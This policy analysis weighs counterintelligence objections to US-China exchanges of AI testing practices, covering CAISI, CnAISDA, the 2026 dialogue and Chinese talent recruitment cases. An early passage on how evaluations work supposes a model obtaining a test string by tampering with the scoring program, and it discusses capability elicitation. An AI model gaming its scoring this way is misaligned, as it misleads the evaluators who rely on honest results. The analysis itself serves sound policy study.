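# Counterintelligence objections to US technical exchanges with Chinese AI evaluators

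## What US and Chinese AI evaluators would exchange, and who they are

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular government dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The American side expects it to include an exchange of practices for testing AI models before companies release them. Critics object to such an exchange on counterintelligence grounds. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking a foreign state's intelligence gathering and recruitment. The critics fear that meetings about safety would also be useful to Chinese spies. How far that fear is justified depends on what the testers do, what they would tell one another, which institutions they come from, and how far the two governments' talks have progressed.

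### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose a government laboratory wants to know whether a new model could break into computer networks. Its staff build 50 small practice networks, plant a security flaw in each, and hide a string of characters where only a successful intruder could read it. They connect the model to one network at a time and give it two hours to find the string. A short program compares the model's answer with the real string. If the model finds 20 of the 50 strings, it scores 40%.

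That 40% depends heavily on choices the staff made. The same model might find 30 strings if it had ten attempts per network instead of one, and perhaps more with better hacking tools or a better-worded instruction. Evaluators use such techniques, called capability elicitation, so that a test does not understate what a model can do. The staff would probably also switch off the safeguards, because they can't measure the skill of a model that refuses to try. They can then run the same 50 tasks with the safeguards on to measure how often the safeguards work. If they see in the logs that the model got a string by tampering with the scoring program, they also learn something about how it tends to behave.

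Some test material is itself sensitive. To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous chemical, an expert has to judge its answers against a marking scheme, and a good marking scheme specifies what a useful answer would contain.

In this debate, a technical exchange is a meeting or series of meetings in which specialists compare methods. On test design, they might discuss how to build practice tasks that resemble a real attack, or how to tell whether a model has already seen the answers in its training data. On scoring, they might discuss how many attempts to allow and which human performance to compare the model with. They might also discuss which settings a laboratory should publish so that others can repeat the test, and what result should prompt a warning to the developer. They can discuss all of this without handing over models, test questions or results.

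Joint testing goes further than this. Two institutions test the same model and compare results, so each sees the other's tools at work and both learn the scores. In late 2024, the American and British government institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, before its release. Sharing a model would go further still if it meant handing over the weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run, study and alter the model without further permission. Many Chinese developers already publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private.

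The American side has described an exchange of practices, the mildest of these arrangements. The boundary between it and the others can be thin, because a specialist who explains a method in enough detail may end up demonstrating it.

### The institutions on each side

The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement agency, and builds no models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the American and British institutes as testing systems from companies in their own countries for, among other things, abilities that would help in a biological or cyber attack. In autumn 2025 CAISI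 also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no Chinese cooperation because DeepSeek releases its models' weights.

China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates more closely as a research network for AI development and safety. Its members are universities, government-backed research centers and ministry institutes, each of which keeps its own identity. Singer and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China in international conversations about AI. It also advised the government, but it did not test models and showed few signs of starting to.

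CnAISDA's standing comes from experts such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. CnAISDA lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but call CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government unclear.

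The testing goes on inside the member institutions:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains models of its own as well as testing them.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also government-backed, likewise does both.

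Some of their evaluations would be familiar to American testers, such as checks on whether a model can advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Others look for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. They were also surprised that the members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial-policy body under the same ministry with little connection to AI. They guess that it is there to coordinate, or to represent economic development interests alongside the safety specialists.

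CAISI is a government body that tests models itself, whereas in China CnAISDA handles the dialogue and its members do the testing. A meeting to compare methods would therefore need people from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory, and some of them, unlike anyone from CAISI, would work for institutions that develop models. How close these institutions are to China's security services is disputed. The published terms of the dialogue, as news organizations have reported them, name neither CAISI nor CnAISDA, so it is also an assumption that these institutions would attend.

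Specialists from the two countries also meet without their governments, in what diplomats call "track 2" talks. Talks between officials are "track 1". Track 2 talks on AI began before track 1 talks. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and international security in 2019. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao. Participants in such meetings cannot make commitments for their governments.

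The official and unofficial channels overlap more on the Chinese side than those labels suggest. Fu and Yao are prominent both in CnAISDA and in the unofficial talks, and Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main route by which policy ideas reach the leadership. For counterintelligence, the most important difference between the channels is probably how much control the US government has over the American participants. It picks its own delegates to an official meeting and can brief them beforehand and question them afterwards. A professor or company engineer who goes to a private workshop may have had no preparation. Banning or restricting the official exchange would leave those private contacts in place.

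### The official dialogue, 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks at a summit near San Francisco. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

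The subject came back under President Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between the two governments. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the first round followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific communication, while the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the new one. The trade teams were a practical choice because they met often and had a stable channel, but the analysis predicted that their role would pull the agenda toward trade matters such as export controls, along with the governance of models. Neither country's trade negotiators specialize in testing AI, so an exchange on evaluation would have to bring in people who do.

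In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would precede Xi's fall visit to the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), their delegations discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

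The two governments formalized the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" in its report of the deal, *Urgent* (2026).

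The agreement gave few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw the agreement's value mainly in the working groups it created, which could keep disputes from escalating. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, immediately set a limit, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An exchange of testing practices can fit within that limit because comparing methods binds neither country to a rule.

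On 8 October, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives more detail on what the Chinese side wanted. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete issues in November. The commentary lists three: agreeing on categories and grades of AI risk, settling which incidents to report and how fast, and placing AI governance in a broader framework that gives China and other countries a full voice.

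That list does not include testing methods, but they are closely related to its first item, because two governments that want to agree on what counts as a severe risk will soon have to say how they would measure it.

The clearest official statement about testing came from Bessent on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Bessent said the dialogue would advance at the coming summit in Shenzhen and that the American side expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, gives no further detail. The statement covers only what the American side expects. It could describe officials summarizing public documents or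 specialists spending days on how to get a model to perform at its best, and these carry very different counterintelligence risks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In public, Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent stressed that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at some length and does not mention an exchange on evaluation. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers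 were using to break into computer systems. In the same week, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

These accounts do not make clear whether specialists compared testing methods in November, in Shenzhen or anywhere else. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. A day later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The accompanying column, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said the Americans expected to discuss something similar. The next fixed date is a fourth meeting of Trump and Xi in 2026, which officials expect in mid-December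 at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

The objections therefore concern an exchange whose participants, depth and subjects the two governments have not yet settled publicly. Critics argue that the meetings would expose American specialists to recruitment by Chinese intelligence, reveal which threats worry Washington, pass on skill in drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and bring Americans together with people who answer to the Chinese state.

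## What a counterintelligence objection claims and how to test it

People who raise a counterintelligence objection to an exchange think the contact itself is dangerous because it gives a foreign intelligence service people to target or information to collect, regardless of what, if anything, the two governments agree to. The objection applies even if no one in the Chinese delegation is a spy. A university scientist might attend in good faith, then go home and tell a ministry official who the Americans were and what they kept asking about.

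Critics of the dialogue also have other complaints, which are easy to confuse with counterintelligence objections. One way to separate them is to imagine that China had no intelligence service. Any complaint that would still stand is not about counterintelligence.

### Objections that do not depend on spying

One such complaint is that cooperation would speed up Chinese AI. RAND's 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can hack, which developers could also use to train a model to hack better. This requires no deception, since Chinese engineers would be using what the Americans had decided to tell them. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss matters such as incident reporting.

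Other critics think Beijing uses talks to stall. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who reviewed the hawkish arguments shortly before the September summit, describes a camp that believes China gives up very little in direct talks and benefits when long negotiations change nothing. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, has a related worry that China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. McGuire still accepts a narrow safety dialogue, provided Washington tightens its export controls at the same time.

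The 2024 talks in Geneva fit a worry about stalling better than a fear of spying. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. A government that hoped to collect testing methods would presumably have sent people who could understand them, though this was only one meeting. Partly because of what happened in Geneva, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both delegations to include genuine technical experts. That is the obvious remedy for stalling, but it makes the counterintelligence problem worse because experts have more to give away than diplomats do.

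A complaint about legitimacy is different again. Kimmel notes that a government may want talks mainly to look like a responsible power. A critic could object to helping Beijing do that even if nobody learned anything from the talks.

The distinctions matter because the complaints call for different responses. Briefing American scientists can help against recruitment and a deadline for results can help against stalling, but neither measure addresses the other problem.

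The boundary is blurred in one case, when an American explains how to get better performance out of a model. A Chinese laboratory benefits from the explanation whether or not an intelligence service is involved, but the exchange becomes a counterintelligence matter if a service steers the questions or passes the answer to people who were not in the room, such as military engineers.

### The argument in four premises

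Written out in full, the counterintelligence argument has four premises:

1. The exchange would expose something, such as a specialist's identity, a testing method or a sign of what worries Washington.
2. The Chinese state would collect it.
3. The Chinese state could not get it as cheaply elsewhere.
4. The loss to the United States would outweigh the gain from the exchange.

All four have to be true of the same item. An exchange covers many items, so the argument can succeed against a session on chemical weapons tests and fail against one on how to report scores. In that case it supports narrowing the agenda, but a critic who wants to stop the meetings altogether needs to show more.

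The claim that an exchange exposes something is nearly always true, since every meeting at least reveals who attends. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways unofficial talks could also give away a country's AI capabilities. A participant might reveal something on purpose to build trust, or might be unable to discuss a subject without accidentally revealing something.

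How much information an exchange leaks depends on its subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluation than on shared safety protocols. They note that testing a model's hacking ability may involve sensitive information, while testing whether it produces false or biased content need not.

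Some supporters of the dialogue would like to start with sensitive subjects. Kimmel asked 13 experts, seven of them former US officials and six from unofficial talks or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible subjects for feasibility and value. The risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was rated among the highest, though the sample was small and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, likewise suggests that the two countries compare the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical risks, which means deliberately attacking the models to find failures. The preference is easy to understand, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

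Members of Congress have been most confident about the claim that China would collect what it could. At a hearing that Quaggin covered for the South China Morning Post, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said China was willing to buy what it could and steal what it could not. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). The same administration agreed to the AI dialogue a few weeks later, so a person can evidently believe that China steals AI secrets and still favor talks.

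Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and security service, and the armed forces among the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk. That makes intelligence collection plausible, but it doesn't establish that either would try to collect at a meeting about test design. The people planning a meeting can't settle this in advance, so they would be wise to assume that the Chinese state will hear whatever the Americans say.

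An exchange may be worth holding even if it causes a real loss. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If that insight outweighs the loss, the objection is not a reason to refuse the exchange.

### Marginal harm in two examples

Once planners assume that a meeting will expose something and that the Chinese state will collect it, much of the dispute is about whether China could have got the same thing elsewhere with as little money, time and risk of getting caught. The answer determines the exchange's marginal harm, which is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. Washington has to weigh that loss against any gain. An intelligence service that could steal a document by hacking still benefits if somebody explains the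 contents over lunch, because it can avoid the work and risk of stealing it.

American and Chinese AI researchers already have a lot of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West. These contacts are less likely than an official exchange to include people who test unreleased models for the US government. Some of these testers may also learn official secrets, because, according to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 began to build a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. The additional harm from an official exchange therefore depends largely on what government testers know that professors don't.

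Suppose an American specialist gives a talk about a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with rules for scoring them. The tasks, the scoring program and a paper describing them have been online for a year. Any Chinese laboratory could easily have downloaded them, so the talk adds almost nothing, even if an intelligence officer in the audience takes notes. Guest and Williams likewise judge that discussions using only published research would presumably have a low marginal effect. The objection fails here because China could have got the benchmark just as easily without the meeting.

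That verdict applies only to the benchmark. When the audience asks questions, the specialist might mention that ten of the tasks are faulty, or that the office has stopped using the benchmark because an unreleased model solved every task in it. Neither fact is in the paper, and the second is a secret about an American company.

Now suppose the specialist's team has spent three months discovering that a model breaks into 30 practice networks instead of 20 if it keeps notes in a particular way between attempts, and has told nobody. Over dinner, a friendly counterpart wonders aloud why the American scores are so high, and the specialist explains the technique in two minutes. Intelligence officers call drawing information out of a person in seemingly ordinary conversation "elicitation". It differs from capability elicitation, though here it revealed a capability elicitation technique. Such techniques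 can be very short. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks.

The marginal harm of the dinner is roughly the time it saved the Chinese laboratory. That is two weeks if the American team was going to publish in two weeks, or three months if the laboratory would otherwise have needed three months of its own experiments, and perhaps more if it would never have thought to look. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the reply that China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of the same secrets anyway, but adds that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up sharply. This answer is fair for insights that last, but weaker for tricks tied to one generation of models, because faster progress would also make those obsolete sooner.

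Both sides can use this test carelessly. Supporters of the exchange can claim that China would get almost any secret anyway, so they should name the other route and estimate how long it would take. Critics should name something the meeting would reveal that isn't already on the internet.

### Who has made the objection

Apparently nobody has yet published the full four-premise argument about AI evaluators. Parts of it are in print, some in debates about other topics.

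| Worry | Nearest published argument | What that argument was about |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence could recruit American specialists | Guest and Williams mention espionage against participants but do not analyze it | Unofficial AI talks |
| Americans could reveal which threats worry Washington | Guest and Williams | Unofficial AI talks, including talks on evaluation |
| Americans could pass on skill in capability elicitation | Bucknall and colleagues; Guest and Williams | AI evaluation, mainly as a boost to a rival's AI |
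| Chinese participants answer to the state | House Select Committee on China | Sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies |

The most detailed warnings come from people who want talks to go ahead and are looking for safe subjects. Singer, for example, wants the two countries to discuss how to organize red teams, but would not let them share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

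The politicians who are most suspicious of China have said much less about evaluation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closest to a direct statement in May 2026, when he told Semafor that an AI dialogue would probably "involve intellectual property theft", but he did not explain how a meeting would lead to theft. In the same article, Republican Senator James Lankford supported talks and Democratic Senator Andy Kim was open to them. In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues went further and urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi that would cover the testing of advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

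Moolenaar's committee has concentrated on stolen models and chip sales. His remark that Chinese companies everywhere are subject to the Communist Party's national security laws was about chips, and a critic who applies it to scientists at a meeting is extending it. The committee has also taken an interest in CAISI. In May 2025, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the Commerce Department to give the testing body a larger role in countering China, citing a need to understand and predict Chinese progress, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). An exchange could serve that purpose, but it would also give Beijing grounds for its own counterintelligence objection, since the American participants would work for a body tasked with studying China's AI.

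There is a similar gap in think tank writing. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony to Congress from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, criticizes chip sales but does not discuss exchanges between evaluators. That omission is weak evidence, because the testimony dates from January, four months before Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written just before their May summit, supports talks and objects only to binding limits on AI, out of concern that China would evade them. Kimmel's review of the hawkish case does not mention spying through the meetings either, and this omission is stronger evidence because the review came out while the dialogue was being debated.

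The recruitment worry has the least support in writing about AI. Guest and Williams say they do not analyze whether attending talks makes participants more vulnerable to espionage, and they invite others to do so. Apparently nobody has published such an analysis for AI evaluators. Critics who raise the worry therefore draw on experience in other fields, such as nuclear weapons research. How far that experience applies depends on whether AI evaluators know secrets of comparable value, and on whether Chinese intelligence would need a meeting to find those evaluators.

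## Talent spotting and recruitment

Critics who fear recruitment worry about both espionage and hiring. An intelligence officer might gradually persuade someone with access to secrets to hand them over, or a Chinese institution might offer a researcher money or a post, often openly. Both begin with talent spotting, which means identifying people who may be worth approaching.

### The recruitment cycle

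*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article by Burkett in the CIA's journal, sets out six steps that CIA officers follow. They spot a person, assess them, develop a relationship, ask them to become a source, train and manage them, and then pass them to a colleague or end the contact. James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, has testified that all intelligence services work this way, so the steps are a reasonable guide to how the MSS recruits.

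Suppose a tester from CAISI goes to a two-day workshop in Shanghai on how to score hacking tests. The MSS gets names, employers and job titles from the list of delegates. It can also infer their specialisms from the sessions, because whoever answers questions about a particular test has probably worked on it.

To assess the American tester, an officer needs to know what secrets the tester can access and what might persuade them to share any. A Chinese scientist who sat beside the tester at lunch might mention afterwards that the tester complained about pay, or about a manager who took credit for somebody else's work. Burkett tells recruiters to look for feelings of being undervalued, which are hard to find in a list of publications.

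The officer then needs a reason to stay in touch, and a workshop supplies respectable ones, such as a promised paper, a question about the scoring program or an invitation to lecture. Burkett recommends small favors, such as help with a visa, because they create a sense of obligation and at least justify another conversation. He also recommends getting the person to agree to something harmless, such as the idea that two countries often need informal channels to understand each other better. Most people who attend a safety dialogue already believe this, often with good reason, so a tester would hardly notice anything odd.

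The first request can be trivial. Burkett mentions an internal telephone directory, and a tester might be asked for the schedule of upcoming evaluations. People like to act consistently, so someone who has shared one document may find it harder to refuse the next. Once the tester is a regular source, they would have an innocent reason to travel to China for later rounds of the dialogue, but American colleagues there might notice an unexplained absence.

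An intelligence officer would rather make a recruitment request in private, so a meeting probably helps more with assessing people and staying in touch with them than with the request itself.

### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

The best-documented Chinese example is the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the MSS's Jiangsu branch who collected foreign aviation technology. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign companies to give paid talks in China. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024), Chinese aviation specialists met Xu before a visit to learn what technology he wanted, talked to the guest during it, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask next. While MSS officers took guests to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers in the guests' hotel rooms, according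 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, received an invitation through LinkedIn to speak at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Zheng specialized in composite fan blades, which no other company had managed to copy. The sender, Chen Feng, claimed to run the university's international exchange office. Zheng accepted, planning to combine the talk with a family visit, and warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information. He did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer without permission.

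The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America vs. Yanjun Xu* (2018), describes what happened next. In Nanjing, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and handed over a business card from a provincial science association. Xu ate with Zheng before and after the talk on 2 June. Zheng received $3,500 for the talk and expenses, and Xu invited him back the following year.

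The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and Zheng agreed to cooperate under a deal that protected him from prosecution. From then on, Xu was in effect dealing with the FBI, and his requests grew quickly:

- On 8 January 2018, Xu offered to find out which technology his side wanted.
- On 23 January, he asked for material on system specifications and the design process.
- In early February, with GE's help, Zheng sent a short document carrying a warning that its contents were proprietary. Xu replied with a list of technical questions. When Zheng objected that some of them touched on GE's commercial secrets, Xu said they could discuss those in person.
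- On 5 February, Xu asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work computer.
- On 28 February, he asked Zheng to bring the computer to a meeting in Europe. There was no need to do everything at once, he added, because "this won't be the last time, right?"

Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April, when he arrived to meet Zheng. He was carrying $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The appeals court later upheld the conviction and sentence. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange.

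The case supports the critics in one important respect, because a guest could have spent the whole day among scientists without meeting anyone who seemed out of place. Xu's colleagues called these visits "exchanges", a real university hosted them, and the specialists in the audience were genuine.

The Zheng case offers weaker support for a ban on official meetings. Chen found Zheng on LinkedIn, and the invitation was private, paid and unknown to Zheng's employer, whereas an official delegation travels with its employer's knowledge and usually at the employer's expense. The case also can't show how much Zheng would have handed over if the FBI hadn't become involved, although he had copied the five files before it did. For AI evaluators, a closer parallel would be a private invitation a few months after an official meeting, from someone the evaluator met there.

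Xu also used an agent in the United States for talent spotting. He gave Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, the names of at least nine potential recruits, and Ji sent back detailed background reports on them. According to the FBI's 2018 complaint, Ji bought reports from companies that sell background checks to the public. Xu evidently didn't need a meeting to list targets or learn basic facts about them.

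### Thousand Talents and Qiming

China also recruits through talent programs, state-backed schemes that offer researchers abroad money or posts in return for work or knowledge. Participants don't necessarily have to move to China. From the late 1990s, China encouraged current and former citizens overseas to pass on what they had learned without moving back, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024).

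The best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008. *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the private intelligence firm Strider, puts the personal award at 1 million yuan, about $155,000, plus a research subsidy of 3 million to 5 million yuan. A branch for scientists under 40 paid half that award and a smaller subsidy.

*Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a November 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Thousand Talents had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017, exceeding its original goal of 2,000. It counted about 200 Chinese talent programs. Strider later counted more than 470, including schemes run by cities and single institutions.

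The subcommittee was especially worried about the contracts. Some required members to keep the terms secret, gave the Chinese institution rights over members' inventions, or prevented members from leaving without permission. Some members set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American research. Strider adds that contracts typically obliged members to host and train visiting researchers from China, often without the American institution knowing. An evaluator who signed such a contract could therefore also become a talent spotter, by choosing which Chinese researchers came to work at the laboratory.

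The subcommittee also described members who took 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China and members who gave false information in grant applications. The report gives no figure for how common such conduct was among the 7,000 members.

China stopped promoting Thousand Talents while American authorities were investigating scientists. A Reuters investigation, based on three sources and more than 500 government documents, found that China quietly revived the program two years later under a new name (The Japan Times, 2023). The main replacement is Qiming, according to the version in South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Signing bonuses were typically 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could also get help buying a home.

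The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees both Qiming and CAICT, one of the institutes that test AI models in China, and runs the Nanjing university that invited Zheng. The ministry is very large, and these links don't show that CAICT recruits for Qiming. But if an American tester impressed a counterpart from CAICT, word could easily reach people who can offer a job, even without the MSS's help.

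Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in the city of Beijing, which would seek 1,000 leading scientists in AI and other fields, mainly from the United States and Europe. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* criticizes the Pentagon for putting only a small fraction of the known programs on its official list, so a scientist can't assume that an offer from an unlisted program is safe. The rule for CAISI's staff should be simpler, because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told federal research agencies to bar their personnel from foreign talent recruitment programs.

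### The scientists who left Los Alamos

Strider's report is the most detailed attempt to measure how this kind of recruitment affected one sensitive American institution, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The lab designs nuclear warheads and also does a great deal of unclassified science. Strider found that at least 162 scientists who had worked there returned to China between 1987 and 2021.

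| Position at Los Alamos | Number who returned to China |
|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 98 |
| Visiting scholars | 49 |

At least 59 of the 162 joined Thousand Talents or its youth branch. Thirteen of the 15 permanent staff joined a talent program, and at least one had held a clearance for top secret nuclear information. Some of those who returned went on to work on hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground.

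Zhao Yusheng's career shows how a recruit can bring in others. While on the permanent staff, Zhao supervised at least 25 postdoctoral researchers, including at least eight who came from China and later returned. One of them filed a Chinese defense patent on technology similar to Zhao's work on penetrating warheads.

Critics of an AI exchange can fairly conclude from this that a person may carry valuable knowledge home without stealing a document. But the total averages about five people a year over 34 years, and Strider doesn't say how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States. Most of those counted were postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars, who had no access to the most sensitive research. They also spent months or years at the laboratory, whereas a delegate to an AI workshop would spend days with foreign counterparts. Strider says it is not suggesting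 that anyone it names broke the law.

### Hiring, undisclosed work and espionage

That disclaimer matters because writing about talent programs often fails to distinguish between legal behavior, violations of disclosure rules, and spying.

Scientists often change jobs lawfully. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people who moved openly in the first half of that year, including a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. If an AI evaluator made the same move, making or accepting the offer would not be a crime. The United States would lose the person's skill, and the former employer could enforce any confidentiality agreement.

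The best-known case of undisclosed work is that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who lied to federal investigators about a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that paid up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of making false statements and of tax offenses. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing secrets to China, and the contract itself was legal at the time. In 2025 he openly took a post in Shenzhen.

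Espionage requires something more, such as stealing protected information for a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Convicted of Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* describes an example from another part of GE. A jury found that Xiaoqing Zheng, who is not the engineer in the Xu case, had conspired with people in China to steal the company's trade secrets, knowing or intending that the Chinese government would benefit. Insiders have also stolen from AI companies.

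An exchange could contribute to any of these, but they need different remedies. A disclosure rule can reveal a secret second salary, but only better pay or more interesting work is likely to keep a tester who wants to leave. Testers on government salaries are obvious targets for generous offers, though American AI companies probably pose a greater recruitment risk at present.

### Whether a meeting adds to the risk

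Supporters of an exchange reply that the names of AI evaluators are already public. Many evaluators sign papers, speak at conferences and list their employer on LinkedIn. This reply nearly settles the objection about spotting, since Xu's associates found Zheng from public information like this. It is weaker for evaluators who do classified work and keep a low profile, but there is little reason to send them to Shanghai.

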